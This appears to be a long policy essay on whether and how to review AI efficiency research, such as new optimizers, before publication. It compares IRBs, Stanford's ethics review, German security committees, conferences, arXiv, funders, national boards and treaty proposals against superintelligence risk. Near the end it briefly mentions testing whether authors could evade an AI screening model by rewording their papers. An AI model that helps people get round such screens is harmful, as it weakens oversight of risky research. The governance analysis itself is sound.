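American universities already have committees that can stop a project. Under the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Most AI research is never reviewed by an IRB. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021), boards like Stanford's consider a study of an algorithm outside the rule because the researchers are not studying people.

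Even if a board received an efficiency paper, it would have to ignore the risks from later use of the research. Under the rule, as published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, boards are not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can ask how a team treated the workers who labelled its data, but not what a company might later do with the team's training method. A university that wants to ask about later uses needs a separate committee.

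That committee could still copy some of the boards' procedures. According to the eCFR, a board must record its votes, its reasons for requiring changes and a summary of any disputed issues, and keep these records for at least three years. Institutions that work together on a project can often rely on one board's review. Under the same arrangement, a paper with authors at five universities would need one decision instead of five. Researchers who did not plan to involve human subjects but later want to must get approval first. An equivalent rule for efficiency research could apply when a method that at first offered a minor saving starts to look more valuable in larger models.

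### Stanford's review of AI grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) deals with the harms to society that an IRB must leave aside. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs competitions for research funding, does not release a grant until the applicants have completed the review.

Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, name a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce each risk, and explain how their own project will apply it. HAI reviews the proposals on merit and sends only the ones it would like to fund to the ESR panel, whose members come from departments including computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two members read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5, a score the applicants never see. The panel then discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some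 applicants to respond.

In its first year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small "seed" grants. It asked all six large teams and ten of the seed teams to respond, three of them more than once, and eventually supported all 41 projects. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the 35 seed-grant teams, and 23 answered. Among respondents, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey is better evidence that researchers can tolerate the process than that the process reduces harm. It records the researchers' own impressions, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

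One seed-grant team wanted to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for environmental purposes. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states could use such models for surveillance, but argued that these states could already collect the data to train their own. The panelists noted that this argument relied on an assumption about what malicious users would find attractive, but they did not require a reply. An efficiency researcher could similarly argue that frontier developers probably already have a comparable method, and a panel of Stanford professors would have trouble checking that claim.

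The panel has also influenced what researchers publish. A team that planned to measure stress at work promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project. A request to add something to a paper burdens an author much less than a request to leave out the main result or wait six months.

The statement would need a different format for efficiency research. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a concrete plan for reducing it. With a training method, a reviewer mainly wants to know how likely the risk is. An author who could show that her method's gain disappears in larger models would have given the best possible answer and would not need a plan.

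Applicants would also need a prompt about frontier acceleration. Stanford's instructions, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, list four common risks: unrepresentative data, failure to involve the people affected, harm to particular groups, and dual use. Like Kaffee and colleagues' checklist, the instructions count only malicious uses as dual use. But they also tell applicants to think about what happens when a company outside their control commercialises the research. A question about very large training runs would fit there.

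### Germany's advisory committees

German universities and research institutes have built a much wider system, but unlike Stanford's, it doesn't control funding. Their committees for ethics in security-relevant research consider work in any field that someone could misuse to harm people, their freedom, the environment or other protected goods. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, count at least 122 such committees or similar bodies, which advise more than 300 institutions. Surveys found at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, and the committees gave outright negative advice in nine of them.

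That is about one case per committee in eight years. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude that worrying research is rare at universities, though some researchers may not have asked for advice. They also acknowledge that many committees do not yet work continuously and can lose the expertise they gain. Someone who judges one case in eight years will learn little from experience. A committee for efficiency research would have too many cases, because a single machine-learning department could send it dozens of papers a year.

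DFG, Germany's main research funder, and Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, describe the committees' procedure in their *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*. A researcher first considers whether her work could be security-relevant. If she can't rule that out, the committee considers how likely misuse is, how much harm it could do, whether comparable results are already public, and what society would lose if nobody did the research. It can recommend a different method or a second assessment once the risks are clearer. It can also recommend that she publish later, leave out the most sensitive results or supply them only on request. DFG and Leopoldina accept not publishing at all only in special cases, when no other measure would work.

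The lead researcher remains responsible for the final decision and can go ahead against the committee's advice. Doing so may still make it harder to publish or get funding, since publishers and funders increasingly ask for a committee's opinion.

| | Stanford's review | German committees |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | An application to a participating grant programme | Usually a researcher's request for advice |
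| Cases | 41 in the first year | At least 124 in eight years |
| Result | 16 teams had to respond, and the panel supported all 41 | 9 negative opinions |
| Who makes the final decision | The funder | The lead researcher |

A German committee that received an optimizer paper could reasonably reply that the paper was outside its remit. In their guide, DFG and Leopoldina are most concerned about research that someone could misuse without substantial further steps, and a frontier developer's lawful training run is not misuse. A university could still choose a broader definition for its own committee, because DFG and Leopoldina deliberately set no universal criteria or red lines.

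### An optimizer paper at a university

Suppose a university set up a committee for efficiency research, and a doctoral student there invented the optimizer whose gain rose from 1.10 to 1.20 as training runs grew. A rule that covered every project on training methods would have sent her to the committee a year earlier, when she had nothing to report. A better rule would require a review once a gain increases across several model sizes, and before the group shows the result to anyone outside. Her professor could sign a statement confirming knowledge of the rule, as biologists do.

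Two people could then read the draft, as at Stanford, and one of them should have experience training large models. Stanford's panelists write their first comments anonymously, and the chairs handle the later discussion to avoid conflict between colleagues. A student would need this protection even more, since one of the readers might later examine her thesis.

The committee would have little power to enforce its advice. A university could make compliance a condition of using its shared computers, but many useful experiments need only a single server, which a research group may own. The university could discipline a professor who posted a paper against the committee's advice, but it would be punishing her for publishing a correct result. The committee would also miss projects that students do in their spare time and work that professors do for companies on days when they aren't employed by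 the university.

Some researchers would probably welcome the advice. When Kaffee and colleagues surveyed 48 people who work on language technology in 2022, only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support in preventing misuse. Respondents mostly thought about misuse while choosing a topic or writing a paper, and less often after submitting it, so a committee that contacted them before submission would reach them when they were more likely to be considering it. But only 48 of the 256 people who started the survey finished it, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to do so.

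### Export law and the freedom to publish

An American university that asked researchers to hold back results could lose a legal protection. Under the Export Administration Regulations, explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. This seldom affects universities, because the regulations do not apply to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The principle goes back to NSDD-189, President Reagan's 1985 directive, which describes fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely.

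Under section 734.8 of the regulations, the exemption covers results only to the extent that the researchers can publish them without restriction. A university or sponsor may still run certain checks, such as a short review to protect patent rights or a search for confidential information that the sponsor supplied. A review for frontier acceleration is not one of these checks, so researchers who accepted a delay might lose the exemption until the delay ended.

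Suppose the committee tells the professor to keep the optimizer private for six months, and two of the five students in her group are Chinese citizens. Discussing the optimizer at her weekly group meeting might then count as an export to China. Whether she would need a licence depends on how the regulations classify the method, and much ordinary technology needs no licence for most countries. But the university would have to find out before the next meeting, and some universities would rather drop the review than do this for every delayed paper.

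A university could argue that the exemption still applies. The regulations define fundamental research as work for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and a wish to slow AI progress is not clearly either kind of reason. German-style advice also restricts nobody until the researcher decides to follow it. Lawyers would probably want an answer from the Commerce Department before relying on either argument. Many American universities already refuse contracts that limit publication, partly to protect the exemption, so a funder whose grants let it veto papers might find few universities willing to accept them.

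### The academic-freedom objection

Many researchers would object even if export law were no obstacle, because they consider the freedom to publish essential to a university. One respondent to Kaffee and colleagues' survey wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Their paper also summarises Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope's case against forbidding research, which is that nobody can predict which advances will have harmful uses, that a ban cannot be enforced internationally, and that people may use such rules to serve their own narrow interests. On a small campus, for example, a committee member could delay a paper that competes with her own group's work.

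Supporters of review can reply that researchers already choose what to release. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few AI researchers always publish the models, data and code that others would need to repeat their work easily, often for practical or commercial reasons. Universities also delay papers while they apply for patents. But the people who hold work back in these cases usually benefit from it. A student who delays her paper to slow frontier AI development gets nothing in return, and she may need the publication to find a job, so waiting is harder for her than for her tenured supervisor.

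Another reply is that academic freedom has limits. In the preface to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert's report, the presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina write that researchers must weigh academic freedom against other constitutionally protected goods. This is a good argument for restricting an experiment that could endanger people's lives, but a weaker one for restricting work on an optimizer, because there it depends on the disputed claim that faster AI progress is harmful. A compulsory review would impose one answer to that dispute on staff who disagree, while an advisory committee could explain the risk and let them decide. Advisory review is easier to defend at a university, though it would delay fewer papers.

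### Conditions on grants

A funder can ask for more than a university can, because nobody has to accept its money. For its *2026 Seed Grants*, HAI expected to make about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each. It still required a one-page ESR statement with every proposal and listed the review's recommendations among its selection criteria. An ethics panel has fewer proposals to read if merit is assessed first. In the previous round HAI chose 29 of 272 teams, according to its announcement *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026), so a panel that saw only the likely winners would have read about a tenth of the proposals.

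Asking applicants whether their project saves compute would flag too many projects. In one of those 29 projects, Madeleine Udell, a professor of management science and engineering, wants scientists to guide AI models in writing software for physical simulations, partly to reduce computing costs. She would have to answer yes, although her project has nothing to do with training larger models. A funder should instead ask whether the project could make it cheaper to train or run a general-purpose model.

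HAI reviews projects before the research begins. Grant holders send a final report with a list of publications thirty days after the project ends, when any preprint may have been online for months. To review papers in time, HAI would have to require each team to report any efficiency gain that grew with scale and wait for an answer before posting. By then the team would have spent most of the grant. To enforce the requirement, HAI could hold back a last instalment until the team complied, or consider a breach when the same professor next applied.

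Other funders ask for less. HAI's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics* requires an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs and expects each grant holder to produce at least one academic publication. A funder that added a prepublication review would have to relax such a condition, because a researcher who agreed to delay publication might otherwise break the terms of her grant.

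Large public funders have long asked about a project's effects on society, but mainly about the good ones. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals on intellectual merit and "broader impacts". In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues note that the NSF and its British and European counterparts word their criteria around public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm. An applicant who expects to cut training costs by a fifth would correctly present this as a benefit. The funder would need a separate question to learn how the saving might change in a frontier developer's training runs.

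Companies fund academic research too. Google evaluates proposals for its 2026 academic awards partly on how well they align with its AI principles. Google could judge whether a training method would work at a large scale, but if it reviewed the research it funded, it would also see promising methods before its competitors did.

### Computing time

A funder that gives out computing time is better placed to notice an important method, because researchers need large machines to find out whether a gain grows with scale. One such funder is HAI, which runs the *Google Cloud Credit Grants* with Google. Stanford researchers can receive up to $100,000 of credits for Google's cloud computers. The listed parts of the application cover the project, planned computation, expected results and budget, but don't include an ESR statement.

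At the earlier assumption of $3 an hour for an H100 chip, $100,000 in credits buys about 33,000 chip-hours, enough for more than 30 training runs of the largest size in Wen and colleagues' optimizer benchmark, while a $75,000 seed grant often goes largely on salaries. If HAI wanted to review efficiency research, it would be more useful to start with the credits.

HAI could release the credits in two stages. The optimizer team would first get a tenth of them, about 3,300 chip-hours, to measure the gain at three model sizes, and would report the results to receive the rest. If the gain stayed flat or shrank as the models got larger, HAI would release the remaining credits and have no further involvement. If it grew, a reviewer would read the work before the team began its largest runs, and the team would agree to contact the reviewer again before publishing. The reviewer would then have measurements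 of the gain, which a funder doesn't have at the proposal stage.

When writing the report, the team would want to impress the people who award computing time without alarming the person looking for risks, and both would read the same results. HAI could reduce this conflict by guaranteeing the remaining credits to any team that had done the planned tests, whatever the gain. Researchers with their own servers would still avoid the process.

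### Ethics flags at conferences

The main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, already have some form of ethics review. At ICLR, a reviewer can tick a box to flag a paper for concerns such as harmful applications, discrimination or privacy. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) counted 107 flagged papers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. When NeurIPS adopted ethics guidelines in 2021, it accepted several papers on condition that the authors made changes and rejected one on ethical grounds.

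NeurIPS authors also complete a checklist that covers their paper's effects on society. The conference's guidelines have said that authors should mention a direct path to a harmful use, such as using a better image generator for disinformation, but need not mention that a generic method for optimizing neural networks could help people train models for fake videos faster. An optimizer like Muon is a generic method of this kind, so its authors could complete the checklist correctly without discussing frontier acceleration.

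A conference could add a flag for efficiency research, but ethics flags have had little visible effect on what researchers do. Nishi and colleagues compared 446 flagged ICLR submissions, all rejected or withdrawn, with later public versions. In 217 cases the authors had made no visible change related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they discussed it. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17 per cent, for example by adding a safety evaluation or tightening access to the data. The researchers could not count projects abandoned because of a flag, so they may have underestimated the effect.

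Nishi and colleagues also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference could easily miss it. The researchers therefore want authors to disclose ethical concerns from earlier reviews when they resubmit.

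Revision would help even less with an optimizer. Researchers can remove people's names from a flagged dataset and publish a safer version, but an optimizer that works equally well after revision speeds up frontier AI development just as much. The conference can therefore only accept or reject the paper. Rejection would make matters worse at ICLR, which publishes all submissions and reviews after its decisions. Anyone could then read the method next to a reviewer's warning that it might be important in very large models. NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

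Nishi and colleagues also suggest that conferences require an early ethics submission, before authors collect data and run experiments. For efficiency research, this would solve the timing problem but create a confidentiality problem. Conferences rely on thousands of volunteer reviewers, some of whom work for frontier developers, and these reviewers would see unpublished ideas.

### Preprint servers

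Conference review usually comes too late, because the authors may have posted the paper before the reviewers receive it. Suppose the student posts her optimizer paper in May, on the day she submits it to a conference that announces its decisions in September. An engineer at a frontier developer could read it that week and test it in June. A rejection in September would deny the student a publication, but the engineer would still have the method. Withdrawing the paper would not undo the release either, because arXiv, the server most AI researchers use, keeps the earlier versions of a withdrawn paper online.

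Before posting a paper, arXiv's moderators check whether it is genuine scholarship in the right subject category, but they do not assess the possible consequences of releasing it. In late 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere, to control quality and workload. BioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, does check new papers for material that could pose a health or biosecurity risk.

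If arXiv introduced a similar screen for efficiency papers, it would flag 508 of 10,000 papers a year under the earlier assumptions, or about two each working day. Someone with the right knowledge could read that many, though a careful decision about any one of them might take weeks. The larger difficulty is that arXiv controls only its own site, so an author it turned away could post the paper on a personal web page within minutes.

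A preprint server could help more by making it easier for authors to wait. It could accept a paper in confidence, record the date, and release the paper automatically when an embargo ended. If another group published the same method in the meantime, the recorded date would prove that the authors who waited already had it. Breit's committee promised physicists similar credit in 1940. Conferences could support this by counting the deposit date in disputes over who was first.

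Such a service would help only authors willing to wait, and it would miss methods that spread as code before anyone writes a paper, as Muon did.

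## Who would have the authority and the expertise to decide?

The student with the new optimizer needs a reviewer who can judge whether its gain will hold in a very large training run, and whether frontier developers already have something like it. Most people with that knowledge work for frontier developers. If one of their engineers reads her draft in May, his employer could be testing the method in June, even if the paper does not appear until winter. If his employer already uses the method, he has a reason to recommend a delay, because publication would give it to competitors. He might still give honest advice, but nobody outside his company could check.

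Former employees have weaker conflicts of interest, though they may still own shares in the company. Their knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI in late 2023, for example, left before it released its reasoning model o1. A confidentiality agreement may also prevent former employees from explaining an objection.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of MIRI estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI development, or thousands if only technical staff at frontier companies are counted. He was estimating how many people inspectors would have to watch under an international ban on frontier research, so his figure includes many who could not judge an optimizer. If one in twenty of 10,000 such researchers could, there would be 500 qualified reviewers in the world, and most of them would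 work for the companies that advocates of review want to slow.

### Six possible decision-makers

The table compares six candidates. Its entries are broad judgements, and individual organisations will differ.

| Decision-maker | Power to bind | Knowledge of large training runs | Conflict of interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety staff | Strong over the company's own papers, if managers support them | The best available | Strong, through salaries and shares | To managers, unless outsiders see the records |
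| University committees | Weak, mostly advice | Usually little | Rivalry between colleagues | To the university |
| Funders | Strong over grant holders only | Little, unless they hire it | Public funders want successful projects, and companies may want the method | To donors, shareholders or the government |
| Professional societies | Over their own journals and conferences | Wide, through their members | Many members work for frontier developers | To members |
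| Independent expert body | Whatever a law or contract gives it | Whatever it can recruit | Depends on whom it excludes | To those who appoint it |
| Government AI institutes | None over papers without a new law | Better on finished models than on training | They need developers' cooperation, and may favour national companies | To ministers and legislators |

Laboratory safety staff come closest to having both authority and expertise, but only for their employer's papers, and they have the strongest conflict of interest. A university committee would be easier to trust, but may have no member who has seen a frontier training run. Professional societies cannot stop an author from posting a paper elsewhere, but they could keep a list of qualified reviewers, with their declared interests, for universities to use.

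Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models for dangerous abilities, largely by agreement with the developers, but predicting whether a training method will work at scale takes different skills. An institute also answers to a government that may want its own country's companies to lead. That government could delay a paper and quietly pass the method to a domestic developer, which would speed up frontier AI development instead of slowing it.

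An independent body would start without authority or expertise, but other organisations could supply both. Funders could require grant recipients to follow its decisions, and laboratories could agree by contract to follow them. Auditors inside AI companies might provide the expertise. Scher suggests placing them there to check that companies obey a ban on certain research, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If the companies agreed, such auditors could also tell the independent body, in general terms, whether a new method resembles one that a company already uses. The body would have to rotate its auditors, since someone who spends years in one company's offices may start to share the company's point of view.

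### What researchers thought in 2019

Most of these organisations would depend on authors' cooperation, so researchers' opinions of review matter. The best evidence is an old survey, conducted in September and October 2019 and reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least some of the questions. Fifty-nine per cent supported prepublication review for "work that has some chance of adverse impact".

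Most respondents also supported sharing all aspects of research, but while 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought the same of the trained model. Withholding only the trained model, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-2, would be consistent with both views, but it would not keep an efficiency method from a frontier developer. Some of the 59 per cent might therefore object to delaying an optimizer paper.

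Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents trusted organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2 ("a fair amount of trust"). The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. National governments and militaries scored lower, and respondents who worked in the United States gave its military 0.73. Authors might therefore accept a decision more readily from a scientific society than from a government institute. But the question was about AI in general, and people can trust an organisation that lacks the knowledge to judge a training method.

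Researchers who cared about AI governance may have been more likely to answer the survey. It also came three years before ChatGPT, when fewer companies were competing to build frontier models and publication was more open. No later survey of similar size seems to have repeated the question about review. Support for review may have grown since, as more researchers came to worry about AI, or fallen as papers became more valuable to employers.

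### A committee with named members

Authors are more likely to accept a decision if they can see who made it and why. Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a procedure with this aim in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Safety researchers would publish their evidence by default and withhold material only for documented reasons. A committee would decide on each restriction, so that researchers could not use an alleged danger as an excuse for secrecy.

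Each committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the field. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. The company must still name an external reviewer when a study claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. If anyone will use the study to justify releasing a model or making policy, Navaie requires a standing body like a university ethics board, with recorded minutes.

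To restrict anything, the committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is, and how serious
- whether measures such as cuts or controlled access could reduce it
- how much the researchers will release
- the date or event that will lead to a new decision.

Any missing part is reason enough to refuse the restriction. A public log records how much the researchers released, the kind of material they withheld, the date of the next decision and the names of the members who signed. Critics can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a restriction that continues past its review date. A second committee considers the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

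Navaie's trial of his scoring system for research papers is not evidence of how well the committees would work. The procedure would also need changes for efficiency research. In Navaie's cases, the lead researcher wants to withhold something and the other members check her reasons, but the lead researcher on an optimizer paper usually wants to publish. If every member had to sign, she could prevent any delay by refusing, so she should present her case and leave the decision to the others. Questions about how large the gain is, how it grows with scale and how long others would take to rediscover it would have to replace the form's first question, which is about misuse.

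The public log creates a harder problem. Suppose a well-known optimizer specialist signs an entry stating that a committee has withheld a training method for six months. Competitors would learn that someone had found a promising optimizer, and perhaps guess at which university. The committee could publish the entry when the delay ended, but then only the author could challenge the decision while it still mattered. Her appeal would also reveal the method to more people, since a new committee of three would need at least two new members.

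Signing the log gives members a reason to be careful about restrictions, but the log doesn't cover approvals. A member who delays a harmless paper can expect complaints, while one who approves a paper that should have been restricted will probably never hear about it. Members would therefore tend to approve too much. Logging approvals too, and checking a sample of them later, would give members a similar reason to be careful when approving papers.

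### A board with binding powers

In the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill on high-risk biology, Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters instead propose a single national board, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. It would be an independent agency whose decisions bind federal funders, while the review body in the government's 2026 policy can only make recommendations. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supports the bill and argues that final approval should move from NIH to a commission free of agency biases and private financial interests.

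The bill is not law. *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*, a notice from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that a Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 on 30 July 2025. GovInfo (2025), the government's official record, shows that on 17 September it joined the list of bills awaiting action by the full Senate, while the House version stayed in committee. Modern Action, a campaign website, still listed it as awaiting action in August 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

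Under the bill, the president would appoint nine members to four-year terms: an executive director, who would need Senate approval, five life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years. No more than four could have present or past ties to certain agencies, including the Department of Defense and NIH's infectious-disease institute. The executive director could not have taken part in federally funded high-risk research in the previous three years. Other members could have done such research but would have to disclose it. If the government's ethics office found that a member had a conflict of interest, the board could exclude that member from a decision or remove them from the board.

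Applicants would state, under penalty of perjury, whether their research was high-risk. The board would have 120 days to decide by majority vote whether an agency could fund a high-risk project. It would weigh eleven factors, including the risks from spreading the information and whether safer procedures could bring the same benefits. An agency that disagreed could ask for a meeting, but the bill provides no second panel like Navaie's. Congress and government auditors would scrutinize the board, and Congress would have access to all its records. The board would also publish a yearly report with any dissenting views, though the report's annex would be classified.

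A similar board for efficiency research would need different exclusions. The bill mostly guards against people with ties to the agencies that fund or conduct the research, whereas the main conflict of interest in AI comes from working for a frontier developer. Requiring members to have left such a company at least three years ago would reduce the conflict but also exclude most people with current knowledge. The limit of four members is more useful, because four people with recent experience at frontier developers could explain how large training runs work without being able to win a vote by themselves, although they would still see the papers.

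The bill would give the board power over grants but not over publication, so an AI board with the same powers would have no control over privately funded work. A law that let the AI board block papers would raise the constitutional doubts that the Justice Department expressed in 1978 about restrictions on publishing cryptography research.

### Ten groups with the same result

Separate local committees have a weakness that a single board would avoid. Suppose ten groups independently find the same method, and publishing it would be a mistake. Each group has its own committee, which has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving publication. The method stays private only if all ten committees decide correctly, so the chance that at least one group publishes is

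1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone.

This calculation assumes that the committees make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading test of small models, they would tend to be wrong together. If they always agreed, the chance of publication would be only 10 per cent. Greater care would also reduce the risk, but if each committee had a 2 per cent chance of error, at least one of the ten would still publish 18 per cent of the time. Each committee's error rate would have to be about 1 per cent to bring that figure down to 10 per cent.

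A single board with authority over all ten groups would make one decision, with a 10 per cent chance of error. If the board covered only seven groups, and three in other countries decided for themselves, the chance of publication would rise to 34 per cent.

The single board does worse when a method is harmless. Ten separate committees would hardly ever keep such a method secret, because one approval is enough to release it. If the board wrongly withheld 10 per cent of harmless papers, no other committee could correct the mistake. Scher also warns that, without adequate safeguards, controls on research could become tools for political repression or for suppressing legitimate work. A right of appeal therefore matters more with a national board than with a university committee.

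Local committees could reduce the curse by sharing a confidential register. Before approving an important paper, a committee could check whether another had considered the same method. If the other had decided to wait, the first would normally wait too. But if ten university groups have found a method, frontier developers have probably found it as well, so a delay would achieve little. The register would be most useful for a method that two or three groups had found and frontier developers had missed. With three groups, the chance of a wrongful release is still 27 per cent.

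### Security and workload

A register or a central panel would attract thieves. Someone who broke into one university's computers might find one withheld paper, whereas the panel's files would contain the most important methods from many universities, which experts had already picked out from thousands. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and that companies' security is unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A panel with a smaller budget would probably do no better.

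People can also leak. The biology bill allows for nine board members and 25 staff. If each of the 34 had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking something in any month, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about a third. The panel could reduce the risk to each paper by letting only three people read it. At the same rate, the chance that one of the three would leak something during a six-month delay is less than 2 per cent. Deleting files at the end of each delay would also leave less to steal.

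The biology bill requires security clearances and limits the board and its staff to US citizens. In AI, the citizenship rule would exclude many of the best-qualified researchers at American universities and companies because they are not citizens. Clearances would also do little about the main conflict of interest, since a loyal citizen can still help an American employer.

AI systems could take over some of the reading. Scher suggests automated classifiers to speed up prepublication review, and software that inspects a company's code and reports only whether the code breaks the rules. A panel could use similar tools to screen papers before any person opened them. Using a commercial model over the internet would send the papers to a frontier developer, so the panel would have to run an open model on its own computers. It would also have to test whether authors could get past the model by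 changing their wording.

Such a screen would keep the workload manageable. Suppose again that 10,000 papers arrive in a year, the first screen flags 508 and a second reader passes on 31. About four full-time staff could spend a quarter of an hour on every paper and a day on each of the 508 flagged. The biology bill's authorised budget of $30 million a year would easily cover their salaries and a good deal of computing time for test runs.

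The last 31 papers would need the scarce experts. If two experts each spent two weeks on every paper, the reviews would take 124 weeks of work a year. Thirty experts could share this by giving about four weeks each and keep their usual jobs. But many of those jobs would be at frontier developers, and each expert would return to work knowing roughly two withheld methods.

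## What would be lost by holding efficiency results back, and who would gain?

Some advocates of restriction want governments to be able to limit how much compute anyone may use to train AI. They worry about efficiency research because, as methods improve, people can train more capable models within the same limit. Others value the research because it lets people with few chips do more, which is part of what worries these advocates.

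### Compute limits and better methods

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett, who also compiled the list of 36 published methods, considers a plan in which states ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. For such a plan, his colleagues Scher et al. suggest banning runs above 10²⁴ operations, requiring approval for runs above 10²², and letting anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100 chips unmonitored.

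If methods improve threefold a year, then in about 4.2 years a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, would produce as good a model as a run of 10²⁴ does now. Barnett cites estimates of progress as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten this to about 13 months. Hidden clusters would also become more useful. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. After two years of threefold progress, they could train an equally good model in less than seven months.

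Publication matters more to this argument than to the argument about frontier acceleration. A method that Google keeps secret still improves Google's models, but it doesn't help someone with 16 chips in a warehouse. Barnett also classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method. That gives advocates a reason to act before any compute limit exists.

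Barnett does not propose this. He thinks governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he leaves the scope of those limits open. For now he recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor chips, tracking AI capabilities, and diplomacy between the United States and China. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes closer to proposing it. The paper says governments and developers may need to restrict what people can publish about high-risk training methods, and lists rules, funding and social norms as possible ways to discourage efficiency research.

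A narrower restriction might cover only distributed training, which spreads one training run over chips in many places. Distributed training could let someone train a large model on many small clusters, each below the size that governments monitor. Barnett notes that frontier developers and smaller groups still publish such methods. Reviewers could recognise these papers more easily than papers on efficiency in general. But a restriction would still have a drawback, because the same methods could let several universities combine their chips.

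### A treaty that would ban publication

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement goes much further than prepublication review. It would restrict general-purpose AI research that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop superintelligent systems. An international body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited, which nobody could conduct. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

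In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, which is broader than the word "dramatically" suggests. The difference matters because they want to stop gradual progress as well as rare leaps like the Transformer. Six improvements, each by a factor of 1.2, would together make training about 3 times as efficient, which is a year's progress at the rate they assume, yet none of the six is dramatic. A rule limited to dramatic improvements would therefore miss most of the gradual progress, but a rule broad enough to catch it would cover much of machine learning.

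Scher and colleagues suggest that a country could start with publication and funding. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so rules that made such work unacceptable could have a large effect. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Whether the Act is constitutional remains unresolved. In 1979 the government went to court over an article on the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

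Under publication review, a laboratory can still use a method it withholds. The draft also addresses this weakness by having inspectors check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. They would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of prohibited research. Frontier developers would then lose the most, because they could no longer train their largest models.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. They justify the restrictions by the danger of superintelligence, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a ban would not reduce it, has little reason to accept the restrictions.

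### Calls to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later the number had passed 1,200, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted in *Import AI 467*, does not mention limits on publication.

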